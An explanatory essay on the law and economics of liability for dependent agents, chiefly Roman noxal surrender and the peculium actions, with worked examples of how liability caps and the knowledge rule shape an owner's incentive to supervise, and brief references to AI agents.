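# Liability for the acts of dependent agents, from Roman slaves to AI, and the owner's incentive to supervise

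## How liability gives an owner a reason to supervise

Liability for dependent agents is the part of private law that determines who pays for harm caused by an actor that makes its own choices but belongs to or works for someone else. Roman law had such rules for a household's slaves and children. Later legal systems needed them for servants and employees, and lawyers now argue over AI agents, which are software systems that use tools or accounts to carry out tasks over many steps without a person approving each one. Depending on the rule, the owner may be able to hand the wrongdoer over to the victim instead of paying, may owe no more than a separate fund contains, or may owe the whole loss even without being at fault. Since the owner is often the only person able to control the agent, the choice of rule also affects how closely anyone supervises it.

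Suppose a courier company's driver is running late, jumps a red light and breaks a cyclist's leg. The company's managers were miles away, but months earlier they had decided whether to check his driving record, whether to set a schedule that a careful driver could keep, and whether to put a speed monitor in the van. If the cyclist can collect damages only from the driver, who probably has little money, the accident costs the company almost nothing and such measures look like pure expense. If she can collect from the company, they may save the company more than they cost.

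### The parties and the rules

The driver is a *dependent actor*, meaning a person, animal or machine that acts with some independence but whose acts the law attributes to someone else, if to anyone. The company is the *owner*, the party that has to answer for him. "Owner" is literally true of a dog's keeper but is shorthand for an employer, the developer that trains an AI model, or the deployer, the business that puts the model to work. *Oversight* is everything an owner does to select, instruct, watch, restrict and correct a dependent actor.

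Much of the oldest evidence comes from slavery, in which the law treated people as property. The law of slavery is relevant here only as evidence of how liability rules affected owners, and nothing in it is a model for how to treat anyone. We also shouldn't assume that its rules had modern purposes. Parisi, Pi and colleagues, in *Deterrence of Wrongdoing in Ancient Law*, think it unlikely that the earliest legal institutions consciously aimed at deterrence, even where their rules had that effect.

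Two basic rules govern most accidents. Under *negligence*, an injurer pays only if he took less care than the standard the courts have chosen (Shavell 2005, *Liability for Accidents*). Under *strict liability*, he pays for the harm he causes however careful he was. Negligence is by far the more common rule. Courts generally keep strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) objects to the requirement that the activity be uncommon.

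*Vicarious liability* makes one party answer for a wrong that another committed. An employer is liable for the torts (civil wrongs) of employees who act within the scope of their employment, according to Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*. Courts decide what falls within that scope by looking at the type of work and the employee's motive (Geistfeld 2024). A driver hurrying through his round is clearly acting within it. The liability rests on the employment relationship, so it applies even where the employer breached no duty of care, according to Open Casebook's *Restatement (Second) of Agency on Respondeat Superior*. For the employer, vicarious liability therefore works much like strict liability, although the employee must normally have done something wrong.

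An owner can also be liable for its own carelessness. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) separates vicarious liability from negligent hiring and negligent supervision, and applies these categories to AI agents that book travel or draft insurance claims. An injured person who alleges negligent supervision has to prove what the owner failed to do, which vicarious liability does not require.

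### The owner's calculation

Economists reduce the owner's problem to one sum. Let *s* be the level of oversight, *c(s)* its cost, *p(s)* the chance of harm at that level, and *L* the amount the owner must pay if harm occurs. The owner picks the *s* that minimises

*c(s) + p(s)L*.

More oversight raises the owner's supervision cost, *c(s)*, and lowers the expected liability payment, *p(s)L*. If oversight can vary smoothly, the owner adds to it until the last unit costs as much as it saves in expected payments, where *c′(s) = −p′(s)L*. The law affects this choice only through *L*.

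Suppose an accident on a delivery round would cause a cyclist 1,000 in harm. The risk is 10% with no oversight, 4% with basic oversight, which costs the company 20 per round, and 1% with full oversight, which costs 45. If the company is strictly liable and can pay the whole 1,000, its expected cost per round is 0 + 100 = 100 with no oversight, 20 + 40 = 60 with basic and 45 + 10 = 55 with full. It therefore chooses full oversight, which is also best for everyone taken together because the company's costs include the cyclist's expected loss.

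A negligence rule also leads the company to choose full oversight. Suppose the courts treat full oversight as the required standard. A company that meets it pays 45 and owes nothing if an accident happens. A company that drops to basic oversight pays 20 and has a 4% chance of owing 1,000, for an expected cost of 60. The incentive to supervise is stronger under negligence than under strict liability, because dropping to basic oversight costs the company an extra 15 under negligence and only an extra 5 under strict liability.

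Negligence also demands more of the courts. Under strict liability, as Shavell notes, a court needs to know only how large the harm was. Under negligence, it has to work out the right level of care and then find out how much care the defendant took. The standard therefore leaves out any care the court cannot observe. His example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, and much of supervision is similar. A court can establish that a manager received a weekly safety report, but it can hardly tell how attentively she read it. Strict liability gives the company a reason to want the report read attentively, because doing so reduces the number of accidents it pays for. Under negligence, an owner who fears that a court will wrongly find against him may also take more care than is worthwhile. And the simple sum leaves out the records that monitoring creates, which a victim may later use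 against the owner.

Besides choosing how carefully to run each round, the company chooses how many rounds to run, which economists call the *activity level*. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, first worked out why the distinction matters. With full oversight, each round costs the company 55 under strict liability but 45 under negligence, because a company that has met the standard leaves the remaining expected loss of 10 with cyclists. If a round brings in 50 before these costs, the company cancels it under strict liability. Under negligence the company runs it at a profit of 5, although it costs the company and the cyclists 55 together, more than the 50 it brings in. Negligence can therefore lead a company to supervise its agents well but use them too often.

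Strict liability is not always the better rule, because victims also make choices. Cyclists, for example, decide how carefully and how far to ride. Shavell reports that no liability rule based only on the two sides' care can get both care and activity right for both of them, because whoever is sure of compensation has too little reason to cut back on the activity. The case for strict liability is stronger where controlling the owner's activity matters more than controlling the victim's.

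### Strangers and contract partners

A bank that lends to the courier company can protect itself by reading the accounts, charging a higher rate, asking the shareholders for a guarantee, or refusing the loan. The cyclist never chose to deal with the company and had no chance to set terms. For this reason, Hansmann and Kraakman (1991), in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, would keep limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they put into a company, for contract debts but not for torts. When the rule also covers torts, the firm's owners alone decide how much of their property to expose to victims' claims.

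Injured workers and customers harmed by defective products are hard to classify, because they had a contract with the firm but may have known nothing of the danger. Hansmann and Kraakman ask whether people in the victim's position could have assessed the risk beforehand and refused to deal with the firm. If they could not, the victim's claim should be treated like a stranger's.

Whether a courier's customers reward oversight depends on what they know. Suppose the accident destroys a customer's parcel worth 1,000 and the company owes nothing for it. A customer who can see each courier's record will add the expected loss to the price, compare totals of 100, 60 and 55, and choose the courier with full oversight, even without liability. But if customers know only the average risk in the trade, no courier can charge extra for oversight that customers can't see, and none will supply it. This reasoning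 applies Shavell's analysis of product risk to the courier example. A limit on contract debts may therefore do little damage to oversight where the other party can investigate, but the same limit on accident claims removes the only financial pressure that strangers can apply.

### When the owner cannot or need not pay in full

The analysis so far assumed that *L* equals the harm, but it is often less. A *liability cap* is any rule or fact that keeps the owner's payment below the full harm, such as a statutory maximum, a right to surrender the wrongdoer, a company with few assets, or an empty bank account. Someone who cannot pay the damages he owes is *judgment-proof*. The standard account of the consequences is Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), which observes that a person with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes him liable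 for $30,000.

Applied to the delivery round under strict liability, caps of 500 and 300 change the company's totals as follows.

| Oversight | Cost | Risk | Total, no cap | Total, cap of 500 | Total, cap of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 100 | 50 | **30** |
| Basic | 20 | 4% | 60 | **40** | 32 |
| Full | 45 | 1% | **55** | 50 | 48 |

With a cap of 500, the company chooses basic oversight, and with a cap of 300 it chooses none. It switches where two adjacent levels of oversight have the same total cost. Full and basic oversight cost the same when 45 + 0.01*L* = 20 + 0.04*L*, which gives *L* ≈ 833. Basic oversight and none cost the same when 20 + 0.04*L* = 0.10*L*, which gives *L* ≈ 333.

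A cap of 900 would thus not reduce oversight, partly because the example has only three levels to choose from. In Shavell's model, care varies continuously and rises with the injurer's assets, and an injurer whose assets are below some level takes none. In the example, when the cap falls below 833, the combined cost to company and cyclists rises from 55 to 60 per round. When it falls below 333, the cost rises to 100. If the example is any guide, a low cap is far worse than a moderate one, though what counts as low depends on how much oversight costs and how well it works. Later sections cover the measured effects.

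The cap also leads the company to run too many rounds. With a cap of 300, a round costs the company 30 but society as a whole 100, so the company will run a round that is worth only 35 to it. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and spends too little on its safety.

Under negligence, full oversight stays worthwhile at lower liability caps than under strict liability. A company that meets the standard pays 45 whatever the cap is, while one with only basic oversight expects to pay 20 + 0.04*L*. Full oversight is therefore cheaper whenever *L* is above 625, compared with 833 under strict liability. Shavell proves more generally that injurers need fewer assets to have a reason to take proper care under negligence than under strict liability.

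His proof assumes that care takes effort but does not use up the injurer's money. A later reply, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, argues that the ranking reverses if care costs money. Victims cannot collect money already spent on precautions, so precautions are effectively cheaper for a strictly liable owner who expects to go bankrupt. The objection is sound in principle, but its strength depends on how likely an accident is. If the courier pays for oversight out of its limited assets, the 833 becomes 845 and the 625 becomes 645, so negligence still ranks higher.

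Owners can also cap their own liability. Hansmann and Kraakman describe firms that put hazardous work into separate subsidiaries, finance it with debt, or dissolve the company before slow-developing injuries come to light. *L* is then partly the owner's choice, and the owner can spend money on lawyers to lower it instead of on supervision. Harm that victims can't trace to the owner also weakens the incentive to supervise. If victims can identify the courier in only three accidents out of ten, its expected payment per accident is 300 and it will again choose no oversight, however rich it is. The textbook remedy for untraced harm is to divide the damages by the chance of being caught.

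### Moving liability to someone who can pay

The judgment-proof problem is also one of the main arguments for holding owners liable. The threat of damages gives a driver with savings of 300 as little reason to be careful as it gives a company whose liability is capped at 300, but the driver's employer may have the full 1,000 to lose. Shavell therefore lists vicarious liability among the remedies, provided that the second party has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. The idea predates the economic analysis. Miceli (2013), in *Collective Responsibility*, cites historians of Roman law who held that innkeepers and ships' captains answered for their staff partly because victims needed "a better defendant" than a workman without means.

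The state can also require owners to hold a minimum amount of assets or buy liability insurance. Shavell (2005) explains in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that either requirement may exclude people with few assets whose activity is worthwhile, and that insurance weakens the incentive to take care if the insurer cannot see how much care the insured takes.

Control is the condition that owners most often dispute. Shavell gives the example of a homeowner whose parcel is on a delivery truck when the truck hits someone. Making the homeowner pay would add lawsuits but hardly any safety, because the courier company, not the homeowner, hires the driver and can tell him how to drive. Other owners have partial control. They can choose an agent and give it instructions but cannot follow what it does from hour to hour. Watching the agent more closely may achieve little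 for the effort, so liability may mainly affect their activity level, meaning how often they use the agent and for which tasks.

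## Handing over the wrongdoer: noxal surrender in Roman law

A Roman master could limit what he owed for a slave's wrong by giving up the slave. If the slave stole a neighbour's silver or burned down his barn, the neighbour sued the master, and a master who lost could either pay the damages or hand the slave over for good. Lawyers call the handover *noxal surrender* and the lawsuit a *noxal action*, from *noxa*, a word for the wrongdoer. The action covered *delicts*, which were private wrongs such as theft, robbery, insult and damage to property. Other rules governed a slave's contractual debts. Since a master who surrendered the slave owed nothing more, the slave's value capped his liability, much like the caps of 500 and 300 in the courier example.

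Gaius, a jurist of the second century AD, described the action in the *Fourth Commentary* of his textbook. In 533 the emperor Justinian issued a new textbook, which Moyle (1913) translated in *The Institutes of Justinian*. Most of the detailed rules come from the Digest, a large collection of extracts from earlier jurists that Justinian published in the same year. Scott (1932) translated it in *The Digest or Pandects*.

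### From revenge to a choice

Surrender probably began as a way to give the victim revenge. Klausberger's *Actio de Pauperie* (2025) compares the Twelve Tables, Rome's law code of about 450 BC, with a law that Plutarch ascribed to the Athenian statesman Solon. Solon's law gave the victim of a dog bite the dog but no money. The Twelve Tables let an animal's owner pay for the damage instead, although they mentioned surrender first. Buckland's *The Roman Law of Slavery* (1908) describes a similar development for slaves. Payment started as a price that the two sides agreed on in place of vengeance, and later the victim could demand it as a right. Some classical jurists came to regard payment as the main liability and surrender as the alternative.

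By the time of Gaius, surrender had become a protection for the master. Gaius wrote that it would be unjust for a father or master to lose more than the wrongdoer's body through the misconduct of a son or slave. Justinian's textbook makes the same argument about slaves. Both texts justify this limit on liability as fair to the master, and neither discusses whether it would make him less watchful.

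Gaius applied the rule to children as well as slaves. A father surrendered his son through a ceremonial sale, and the jurists disagreed about whether this took one sale or three. Justinian's compilers reported that the practice had died out. They approved of the change because they thought no one could bear to give up a son in this way, let alone a daughter. Victims could sue a son personally instead. The compilers kept surrender for slaves and called the reasoning behind it excellent.

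### How the action worked

The victim sued whoever had the slave in his power when the case began. According to the jurist Ulpian, this meant the person able to produce the slave in court. That was usually the owner, even if he had lent the slave to someone else. It could also be someone who possessed the slave without owning him, whether he wrongly believed he was the owner or knew he was not. Gaius thought it absurd to make the honest possessor defend a lawsuit while the dishonest one escaped it.

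The damages were the same as for a free wrongdoer. A thief owed a penalty of twice the value of what he stole, or four times if he was caught in the act. Under the lex Aquilia, the main statute on damage to property, anyone who unlawfully killed another man's slave or herd animal owed its highest value in the past year.

A master did not have to defend his slave and could instead transfer him to the victim straight away. If the master neither defended nor surrendered a slave who was present, the praetor (the magistrate in charge of private lawsuits) allowed the victim to take the slave away and become his owner. A master who fought the case and lost could still choose between paying and surrendering the slave.

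Surrender was normally permanent, but a slave who raised enough money to compensate his new master in full could ask the praetor for his freedom, even if the master objected. The claim against an innocent master lapsed if the slave died before joinder of issue, the formal step that opened the trial proper. In a damaged passage, Gaius wrote that a master could free himself from liability by handing over the slave's corpse.

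### Selling, freeing or hiding the slave

Liability followed the wrongdoer. If the master sold the slave, the victim sued the buyer, and if the master freed the slave, the victim sued the freedman. The victim did not have to find out who had owned the slave on the day of the wrong.

A master could not reliably avoid the loss by selling the slave quickly. A buyer who knew of a claim for 1,000 would pay nothing for a slave worth 500, because he would soon have to pay the claim or give up the slave. Klausberger explains that the jurists treated a pending noxal claim as a defect in the slave, so a buyer who did not know of it could return him or recover part of the price. Sellers were liable even for defects they had not known about, because, in Scott's translation, "a vendor can readily obtain knowledge of these matters". The loss therefore tended to return to the earlier owner, who had been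 in a position to supervise the slave, provided that the buyer could find him and he could pay.

A master who got rid of the slave to defeat a claim, for example by ordering him to run away, as the jurist Paul described, lost the right to surrender him. If the master had fraudulently sold or freed the slave, the victim could sue either the master or the new owner or freedman. If the master denied having the slave, the praetor let the victim either demand an oath or go to trial and, if he proved the denial false, win the full damages with no option of surrender. For a slave worth 300 who had done damage of 1,000, a false denial could cost the master an extra 700. The master could safely withdraw the denial until the parties joined issue.

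Runaways were a harder case. Ulpian wrote that a fugitive was not in his master's power, since the master could not produce him. But elsewhere, following the earlier jurist Julian, he held a fugitive's owner liable under the lex Aquilia. The two statements are compatible if the owner remained liable during the flight but the victim could enforce that liability only after the slave returned. This reading fits another passage, in which Ulpian allows a new suit against a master who had sworn that he did not have the slave and later got him back. Excusing the master in the meantime probably did little to weaken his incentive to prevent escapes, because he had already lost the slave, which was the most that a noxal action could take from him.

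### What the master knew

Under a *knowledge rule*, an owner lost the cap if he knew of the wrong and could have prevented it. Ulpian wrote that if a slave killed someone with his master's knowledge, the master owed the full damages, as though he had done the killing himself.

The jurists held that a master lost the right to surrender his slave only if he knew of the wrong and could have prevented it. Paul gave the example of a master who sees his slave do damage across a river, against the master's will, but cannot stop him. That master keeps the right to surrender. Ulpian discussed a slave who leaves an object on a ledge over a street, where it could fall on someone. If the master did not know, he could pay the fine of ten *solidi* (gold coins) or surrender the slave. If he allowed the object to stay there, he was liable on his own account.

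The rule had not always applied to every delict. The jurist Celsus reported that a master who knew of a theft faced only a noxal action under the Twelve Tables, but was directly liable under the lex Aquilia. He thought that slaves were meant to refuse orders to do wrong under the older law, but were excused for obeying under the newer one because they would have been killed for refusing. Ulpian preferred Julian's view that the slave remained answerable alongside his master. The victim could then sue over either's liability, but could not collect twice.

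A master's knowledge was hard to prove. If the victim sued for the full amount without mentioning surrender and then failed to prove that the master knew, he could not bring a noxal action afterwards. Suppose that a slave has certainly done damage of 1,000. If the slave is worth 500, the victim gains by alleging knowledge only when his chance of proving it is above 50%. If the slave is worth 300, a chance above 30% is enough. The threat of full liability was therefore more serious for the masters of cheap slaves, whose liability was capped at a lower amount if knowledge wasn't proved. The victim could reduce his risk by changing to a noxal action during the trial.

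A master could lose the cap on his liability even if he did not know of the particular act. The jurist Proculus considered a tenant whose slaves burned down the farmhouse. Normally the tenant could limit his liability by surrendering them. But if he kept slaves who habitually committed crimes, he was liable for the damage because he had such slaves. This comes close to modern liability for negligent hiring or supervision, since it depends on the tenant's choice of whom to keep.

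When two people owned a slave and only one knew of the wrong, the jurists treated their liabilities separately. Suppose the damage is 1,000 and the slave is worth 300. The unaware owner could surrender the slave, and the victim could then pursue the other owner for the remaining 700. Paul thought it unjust for the knowing owner to escape liability because a worthless slave had been surrendered. If the knowing owner paid the whole 1,000, he could recover from an equal partner only half of the slave's value (150), instead of half of the damages (500). An owner who had ordered the wrong could recover nothing. The limit on each owner's liability therefore depended on his own conduct rather than his partner's.

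### Several victims and several slaves

Surrendering a slave could end the claims of several victims. If a slave had injured three people, the master could hand him over to the first to obtain judgment, and the other two could not then enforce their claims. But a master who paid the first victim and kept the slave remained liable to the other two.

Without a limit, ten slaves who together stole goods worth 100 would each have owed a separate penalty of 200, and their master would have had to pay 2,000 or surrender all ten. The praetor limited the victim to what he could have recovered from a single free thief, here 200. The value of any slaves the master surrendered counted toward that amount. Gaius thought the same limit should apply to property damage, and explained that an owner should not lose all his slaves over one offence. *Slave 'Crime and Punishment'* (Donati, 2022) quotes Ulpian's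 rule that the master had the benefit of the limit only if he did not know of the theft or had forbidden it.

Slaves could also have slaves under them. Paul gives the example of a slave who captains a ship with his own underslave in the crew. If the underslave did damage, the master surrendered only him, unless the captain had ordered the act or knowingly allowed it. In that case the legal action concerned the captain, who was presumably worth more. Paul thus applied the knowledge rule to a slave in charge of another slave, and what the slave in charge knew could raise the limit on the master's liability.

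### Animals and the English deodand

Owners of four-footed animals had the same choice between paying and surrendering, under an action now known as the *actio de pauperie*. *Pauperies* was damage by a creature that, in Ulpian's view, could do no wrong because it lacked reason. The victim therefore did not have to prove that anyone was at fault. In one case, a groom was leading a horse to an inn's stable when the horse sniffed at a mule, which kicked out and broke his leg. The jurist Alfenus advised that the groom could sue the mule's owner. As with slaves, the liability passed to whoever owned the animal when the victim sued, and an owner who falsely denied that it was his had to pay in full.

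If the real cause was a careless driver, an excessive load or someone who had provoked the animal, the victim had to sue the person at fault. Klausberger concludes that the owner's liability was subsidiary to liability for fault. The person at fault could not surrender the animal instead of paying damages, so a careless handler could owe more than the absent owner would.

The action did not cover wild beasts. If a bear escaped and hurt someone, the victim could not use this action against its former owner, because his ownership ended with the escape. On its own, this rule would have given the keepers of the most dangerous animals the least reason to guard them. The aediles, the magistrates responsible for streets and markets, partly addressed this problem by forbidding people to keep dogs, boars, bears or lions near a public road. An owner who broke the ban owed double damages, or whatever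 sum the judge thought fair if the animal injured a free person.

English law had a similar institution, the *deodand*. From the Middle Ages, if an animal or object caused a person's death, its owner forfeited it to the Crown or paid the value a jury set, whether or not he had been careless. The dead person's family had no right to the money, and the rule did not apply to injuries that the victim survived. Juries usually kept the sums low until the railways came. A locomotive was worth far more than a cart, and juries began to use the deodand to punish railway companies. After a Great Western train ran into a landslip near Sonning on Christmas Eve 1841, killing several passengers, the jury set a deodand of £1,000. Parliament abolished the deodand in 1846. In the same year, it allowed families to claim damages when a relative was killed by another's wrongful act, based on the family's loss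 instead of the value of the object or animal that caused the death.

### The master's calculation

Let *D* be the damages and *V* the value of the slave. A master who neither knew of the wrong nor kept a habitual offender could lose at most the smaller of the two:

*L* = min(*D*, *V*).

With the same harm of 1,000 and the same risks and costs as in the courier example, the master of a slave worth 900 has an expected total cost of 90 with no oversight, 56 with basic and 54 with full, so he chooses full oversight. As under the courier's caps, he chooses basic oversight for a slave worth 500 and none for one worth 300. All three slaves could do the same damage and differ only in price, which presumably depended more on age and skill than on how much harm they could do. Klausberger points out that victims received too little when a nearly worthless animal did great damage.

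The cap weakened the master's incentive to supervise mainly for rare and serious harm, such as fire, and much less for petty wrongs. If a slave worth 300 stole goods worth 100, his master owed a penalty of 200 and would pay it to keep the slave. If victims traced only half of such thefts, the double penalty would have cost the master, on average, about as much as the goods were worth.

A master could also lower the cap on his liability by choosing which slave did a job. With a slave worth 900 on a dangerous task, his expected total was 54, but with one worth 300 it was 30. Other things being equal, it paid to give the most dangerous work to the cheapest slaves and leave them unsupervised. Firms limit their liability in much the same way when they put hazardous work into separate subsidiaries. A landlord had some protection through the lease. The jurist Neratius discussed a tenant's slave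 who fell asleep in front of a furnace and let the house burn down. The tenant was liable under the lease if he had been careless in choosing whom to put there, but a stranger whose house also burned had no lease to rely on.

The incentive became weaker still after a first serious wrong. If a slave worth 900 starts a fire that does 1,000 in damage, his master expects to surrender him. If the slave starts two more such fires before judgment, the total damage is 3,000, but the master still loses only 900. Noxal liability therefore gave the master no reason to prevent the later fires, although the slave had by then proved dangerous. Any incentive to prevent them came from the knowledge rule and Proculus's rule about habitual offenders, both of which could make the master liable for the full amount.

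The incentives are different for a ship's crew. Suppose a sailor who commits a wrong is worth 300 and the captain is worth 900. The master stands to lose 900 if the captain knows of the wrong and lets it happen, but only 300 if the captain does not notice it. He therefore has a strong reason to choose a captain who will not join in or look on, but a much weaker reason to choose an attentive one. The master was in a similar position himself, since the more closely he watched, the more likely he was to learn of a wrong he could have stopped.

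### How masters supervised in practice

Direct evidence of supervision is limited. Donati studied the farming manuals of Cato, Varro and Columella, which advise landowners on how to run an estate worked by slaves but don't record what owners did in practice. The advice mostly concerns losses to the owner, such as theft, idleness and escape. Following it would also have prevented some harm to neighbours, so owners may have supervised their slaves more closely than the calculation suggests, at least on estates they visited.

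Much of the advice concerns the *vilicus*, the overseer, who was usually a slave himself. Cato told the owner to inspect the estate, work out how much labour had been available, and compare the result with the overseer's excuses about bad weather, sickness and runaways. Varro cited an older writer, Saserna, who allowed no one off the farm except the overseer, the steward and one person the overseer chose. If anyone else left and went unpunished, the overseer was to be punished. Columella quoted the view that an overseer who could not read was safer, because he was less able to falsify the accounts.

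Columella also warned against buying land far from home, because slaves whose masters lived a long way off became corrupt and took more interest in plunder than in farming. For remote grain estates he recommended free tenants instead. In economic terms, this lowers the activity level, here the use of slaves, where oversight is hardest. But his concern was the damage slaves did to the estate and its produce, not claims by strangers.

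There is better evidence that by the first century BC Roman magistrates used liability to make masters control their slaves. In his speech *Pro M. Tullio*, Cicero described armed bands of slaves who roamed the fields and pastures and committed murders. The praetor Marcus Lucullus responded with a new action for fourfold damages, so that, in Cicero's account, "all men should so restrain their households" that they did no armed harm to anyone. Cicero was arguing a case under this action and had reason to make the danger sound serious. A larger penalty also deters only a master who has to pay it. A master who may surrender a slave worth 300 instead of paying loses 300 whether the damages are 1,000 or 4,000, but one who knew of the raid and could have stopped it owes the full 4,000.

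## Limiting the owner's debt to a separate fund: the Roman peculium

Noxal surrender dealt with a slave's wrongs. If a slave borrowed money or bought stock on credit, the old civil law gave the lender or seller no claim. Nobody could enforce the slave's promises against him because he had no legal capacity. His promises did not bind his master, although the master owned whatever the slave acquired. *Callistus' Case* (Zwalve, 2002) quotes the maxim that slaves could make their master's position better but not worse.

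The rule protected masters but made their slaves poor business partners, since a careful merchant was unlikely to give credit to someone whose debts no one had to pay. From about the second century BC, the praetors gave creditors six actions against the master. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci (2020) explain in *Agency Problems and Organizational Costs in Slave-Run Businesses* that outsiders then became more willing to rely on a slave's promises, which made it easier for masters to delegate business. Three actions made the master liable for the whole debt, and the other three limited what he owed, usually to the value of the *peculium*, the property he had set aside for the slave to manage.

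### Full liability for authorised deals, managers and ships

If a master had authorised a deal, the creditor could bring the *actio quod iussu* for the whole debt. Gaius, in *Gai Institutiones or Institutes of Roman Law*, thought this right because the creditor had relied on the master's credit more than on the slave's. The permission could cover a single contract or be general, as in Ulpian's example, in Scott's translation, "Transact what business you desire with my slave Stichus, at my risk". The master could withdraw his permission before the slave made the deal. He was also liable if he signed the slave's contract or approved it afterwards.

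The *actio institoria* applied to anyone who appointed a manager, or *institor*, to run a shop or other business. The manager could be free or a slave, and many were boys and girls. Jurists applied the action to moneylenders, muleteers and cloth pedlars, and to a baker whose slave took customers' money for daily bread and failed to deliver it. The owner owed the full amount, but only on contracts within the manager's job, so one appointed to buy did not bind the owner by selling.

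Owners could also put up a notice forbidding people to deal with the manager. According to Ulpian, in Scott's translation, the notice had to be in a conspicuous place and written in plain letters, in a language that local people used. If rain destroyed it, or the manager took it down to deceive a customer, the owner was liable. An owner who kept changing his mind about who could deal with the manager was liable to everyone who did.

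The *actio exercitoria* made shipowners liable in the same way for their captains' contracts. Ulpian thought this remedy was needed more than the one for shop managers, because people could usually investigate a manager but often had no time or opportunity to investigate a captain. The shipowner was therefore liable even for a substitute whom the captain had appointed against the owner's express orders. Hansmann and Kraakman's test for modern companies is similar, since it depends on whether the other party could have assessed the risk beforehand.

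Lenders still had to take some care. Africanus, another jurist, held that someone who lent a captain money for repairs had to know that the ship needed them, and could not lend much more than they would cost. He also could not lend money for a sail on an island where no one sold sails. But the lender did not have to make sure the captain spent the money properly. If the captain borrowed for repairs and later kept the money, the owner had to repay it. The jurist Ofilius thought the owner could only blame himself for appointing such a man.

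### Liability limited to the fund

The *peculium* remained the master's property, and he could add to it or take it back. It could include land, goods, money owed by others, and even other slaves. The master had to actually set the property aside, not just wish it to be part of the fund, but he needed only a general idea of what the fund contained.

With the *actio de peculio*, a creditor could claim up to the value of the fund, even if the master had forbidden people to do business with the slave. A notice outside the shop ended the master's full liability for a manager but not his liability up to the value of the fund. However, the master could first deduct what the slave owed him. Ulpian justified this with the fiction that the master had already sued his own slave before the other creditors could. The others were then paid in the order in which they won judgment, so a late creditor might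 receive nothing.

If a master took property out of the fund to keep it from creditors, or deliberately let the slave run the fund in a way that harmed them, the court counted the missing value as though it were still there.

Under the *actio de in rem verso*, a creditor could recover what the master had gained from the slave's deal. Gaius gives the example of a slave who borrows 10,000 sesterces, uses 5,000 to pay his master's creditor and spends the rest on something else. The master owes the first 5,000 regardless of how much is in the fund, and the other 5,000 only up to the fund's value. The spending had to serve the master's affairs, but it did not have to leave him better off in the end. Ulpian held a master liable for grain that his slave had bought for the household, even if it burned in the granary. The master was not liable for decorative stucco that he had never approved, although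 the creditor could remove it if that did not damage the house.

Under the *actio tributoria*, a master who knew that the slave was trading with the fund lost his priority over the other creditors. The master had to divide the stock and profits of the trade among himself and the other creditors in proportion to their claims, and a creditor who received too little could sue. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci describe this as the liability of a master who knew of the trading and did not distance himself from it.

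Liability rose with the master's involvement. Paul and Ulpian described three levels of liability for the master of a slave who ran a ship. If the master had consented, he owed the whole debt. If he only knew, he had to share the trading assets with the other creditors. If he did not know, he owed only up to the value of the fund. Ulpian considered shipping more important to the public than other trades, so he did not make masters in those trades liable for the whole debt, even if they had consented to the slave's trading with the fund.

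### An insolvent shop

Suppose a slave runs a cloth shop with a fund worth 2,200. He owes 800 to a lender, 400 to a weaver and 400 to his master. The shop then loses 1,200 through bad sales, which leaves assets of 1,000, all belonging to the trade, against debts of 1,600.

If the master did not know of the trading, he deducts his 400, which leaves 600 for the outsiders. If the lender wins judgment first, he takes all 600 and the weaver gets nothing. If the weaver wins first, he gets his 400 and the lender gets 200.

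If the master knew, everyone receives 62.5% of what they are owed. The lender gets 500, the weaver 250 and the master 250. If the master had appointed the slave as manager of the shop, he must pay both outsiders in full. The shop has only 1,000, so he has to add 200 of his own.

| Master's involvement | Outsiders receive | Master is left with | Master's loss from the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know of the trading | 600 | 400 | 600 |
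| Knew and did not object | 750 | 250 | 750 |
| Appointed the slave as manager | 1,200 | −200 | 1,200 |

The last column compares the master's position with the 1,000 he had before the collapse, when the fund held 2,200 and the outsiders were owed 1,200.

Creditors did not always gain by proving that the master knew. The *actio tributoria* reached only the assets used in the trade, and Gaius advised most creditors to claim on the whole fund instead. In this example, the outsiders together do better under the *actio tributoria* only if more than 800 of the 1,000 is in the trade. A lender who expects to win judgment first would choose the fund in any case, since he would receive 600 instead of 500.

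Now suppose the slave had spent 500 of the lender's money repairing his master's house, with the other figures unchanged. Ulpian counted such spending first against what the slave owed his master. The first 400 would cancel that debt, leaving the master nothing to deduct, and the remaining 100 would count as enrichment. The outsiders could then recover 1,100. The master would have repairs worth 500 but would have to pay 100 beyond the fund, leaving him with 400, the amount he had lent.

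### Callistus's case

In 222 a creditor named Callistus, who had made a contract with a slave, wrote to the emperor Alexander Severus. The slave's owner insisted that he owed no more than the fund contained, and Callistus asked whether he could sue for the rest.

The imperial chancery replied that masters were normally liable on their slaves' contracts only up to the value of the fund. Callistus could recover more if the slave had used what he received for the master's benefit, or if the slave had made the contract as part of a business he was appointed to manage. Zwalve points out that the first exception covered only the amount of the benefit.

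The reply stated the law clearly but did not settle whether either exception applied. If Callistus had been the cloth shop's only outside creditor, with a claim for 1,200, he would have received 600 from the fund and needed one of the exceptions to recover the other 600. An outsider might find it hard to prove that either applied. A slave running a shop could be trading with his fund or managing the master's own business, and which it was depended largely on arrangements between master and slave. Zwalve also notes that enrichment beyond the value of the fund was difficult to prove.

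An earlier case shows how a master could become liable by tolerating his slave's unauthorised business. He had put the slave in charge of moneylending, but the slave also took on other financial work, ran up debts and fled with the cash. The official in charge of the grain supply held the master liable. On appeal, Emperor Septimius Severus's legal advisers disagreed because the master had authorised only secured loans, but the emperor upheld the decision. According to Zwalve, the master was liable because he had let the unauthorised business continue for a considerable time. Zwalve adds that the master would not have been liable in full if he had granted the slave a fund instead. An owner who appointed a slave as manager therefore had to watch for unauthorised work, while one who granted a fund could more safely leave the slave alone.

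### Debts and wrongs

The six actions were for contracts. Gaius describes them first and then turns to delicts, for which the victim had a noxal action instead. Ulpian explains the distinction with the example of a ship's crew. Someone who made a contract with an ordinary sailor could not sue the shipowner, but someone the sailor had wronged could. The owner allowed people to make contracts with the captain by appointing him. He gave no such permission when he employed sailors, but he had to take care that they committed no negligence or fraud.

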